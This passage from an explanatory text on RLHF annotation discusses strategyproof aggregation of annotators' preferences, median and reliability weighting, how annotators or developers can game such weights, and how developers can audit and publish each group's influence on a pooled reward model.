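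A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, which is 1% for 100 labellers. The proof builds on a classic result in voting theory that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

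One proposed compromise replaces the average of people's rewards with the median, taken separately for each feature. For A, B and C, separate fits with b = 1 give gaps of +3, −0.5 and −0.5. The average is +0.67, which favours x, but the median is −0.5, which favours y. A can't change the median by becoming more consistent or by exaggerating. Because the median is uncertain, the method looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians. Labellers can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

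The guarantee holds only if the assistant can vary each feature independently. This is doubtful for language, since an answer can't be very brief and very detailed at once. The median also ignores strong minority preferences, much as a majority vote does.

Random dictatorship is fully strategyproof in Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting, because a person who lies affects only the requests on which the system draws them, and makes those answers worse for themselves. Settling each request by its own vote is also strategyproof, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to win. Both results assume that the designer sets the weights before seeing any reports. A developer who weights annotators by reliability estimated from their labels loses the guarantee, because annotators can change their weight by changing their labels.

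### Competence weights for questions with answers

A developer can also confine competence weights to questions with checkable answers. When two responses differ in both accuracy and tone, the developer can ask annotators separately which one contains a mistake and which one they prefer. The developer then weights reports of mistakes by each annotator's performance on test questions, and weights preferences equally. The developer still has to decide how much a mistake matters compared with an unpleasant tone, but can now publish that decision.

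*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, those who provide evidence, and those who have authority over the result. The paper points out that testing annotators against the designers' labels belongs to the first role. A developer who weights people by such a test and then describes the reward as what the public wants is mixing up two roles.

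Several recent proposals weight annotators by reliability without first separating the questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests scoring annotators on several kinds of consistency, including whether their answers stay the same over time and when the wording changes. It would then multiply each annotator's part of the training loss by a combined score, which could be the average of the separate measures or the lowest of them. Someone who scores 0.9 on three measures and 0.2 on a fourth would get 0.73 using the average and 0.2 using the lowest.

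This weight is open to inspection, but it multiplies the one that consistency already produces. If someone with β = 3 gets a reliability score of 0.9 and someone with β = 0.5 gets 0.3, the first person's influence on a small gap rises from 6 to 18 times the second's.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives each comparison more weight in training the more reliable annotators agree on it. This is a sensible way to limit the effect of mistakes, but when people disagree because their values differ, the model learns least from the most disputed questions.

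Published weights can also distinguish between annotators less than they seem to. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a task well suited to competence weights, in which people approve or reject the category assigned to a product. An annotator's weight rises, up to a fixed maximum, after each vote that matches the weighted consensus and falls after each vote that doesn't. Anyone who agrees with the consensus more than half the time drifts towards the maximum, so someone who agrees 60% of the time may end up with nearly the same weight as someone who agrees 95% of the time.

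Annotators can game competence weights by learning to recognise the test questions or, where agreement determines the weight, by copying the likely consensus. Developers can misuse the weights by classifying a contested question as a factual one. A project could guard against such misuse by publishing the types of question it treats as checkable, with examples.

### Reporting influence in a standard model

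A developer who keeps the ordinary pooled model can still report what it does. Some facts are easy to obtain, such as each group's share of the labels and how many of the model's verdicts change when the developer refits it without that group's labels.

A group's effective share of influence is harder to report because it depends on β, which choices alone don't reveal, but the developer can give a range. In the earlier example, 30% of annotators preferred y and 70% preferred x. β times the reward gap was −1 for the minority and +0.75 for the majority. The pooled model with one shared b favours x, which gets 56% of the labels. The table shows how the interpretation changes with the assumed difference in consistency, measuring reward in units that make the minority's β equal to 1.

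| Majority's β divided by minority's | Minority's share of influence | True average gap | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | +0.23 | x |
| 1.75 | 20% | 0 | neither |
| 3 | 12.5% | −0.13 | y |

The developer can publish the table without knowing which row is right. The table shows that x is the better choice on average only if the majority is less than 1.75 times as consistent as the minority. Readers can then ask whether the minority worked in a second language or used a harder interface. If the result stayed the same for every plausible ratio, the dispute about β would hardly matter.

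An audit should also vary the set of answers, because near-duplicates can shift a pooled reward. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving an answer less weight when the data contains many similar ones. In their tests, which used language models in place of human annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard reward model considerably more than the corrected one. The correction depends on how the developer measures similarity, so the audit should report that choice too.

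An audit doesn't change anyone's influence, and the developer can make the results look reassuring by choosing convenient groups or a narrow range of ratios. It would help if the developer committed to the groups and the range before fitting the model, and released the labels with pseudonyms so that outsiders could repeat the analysis.

Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, shows that this kind of release is possible. X publishes the code and the ratings. In the version its developers described in 2022, the algorithm models each rating using how generous the rater is, how helpful the note is, and how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. A note needs a high helpfulness score to appear, and support from people who usually disagree with each other raises that score more than equal support from one side. The algorithm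 also leaves out raters whose past ratings too often conflicted with the outcome, so it shares the weakness of other agreement-based scores. Anyone can run the code to see which raters it leaves out and what would happen if it included them.
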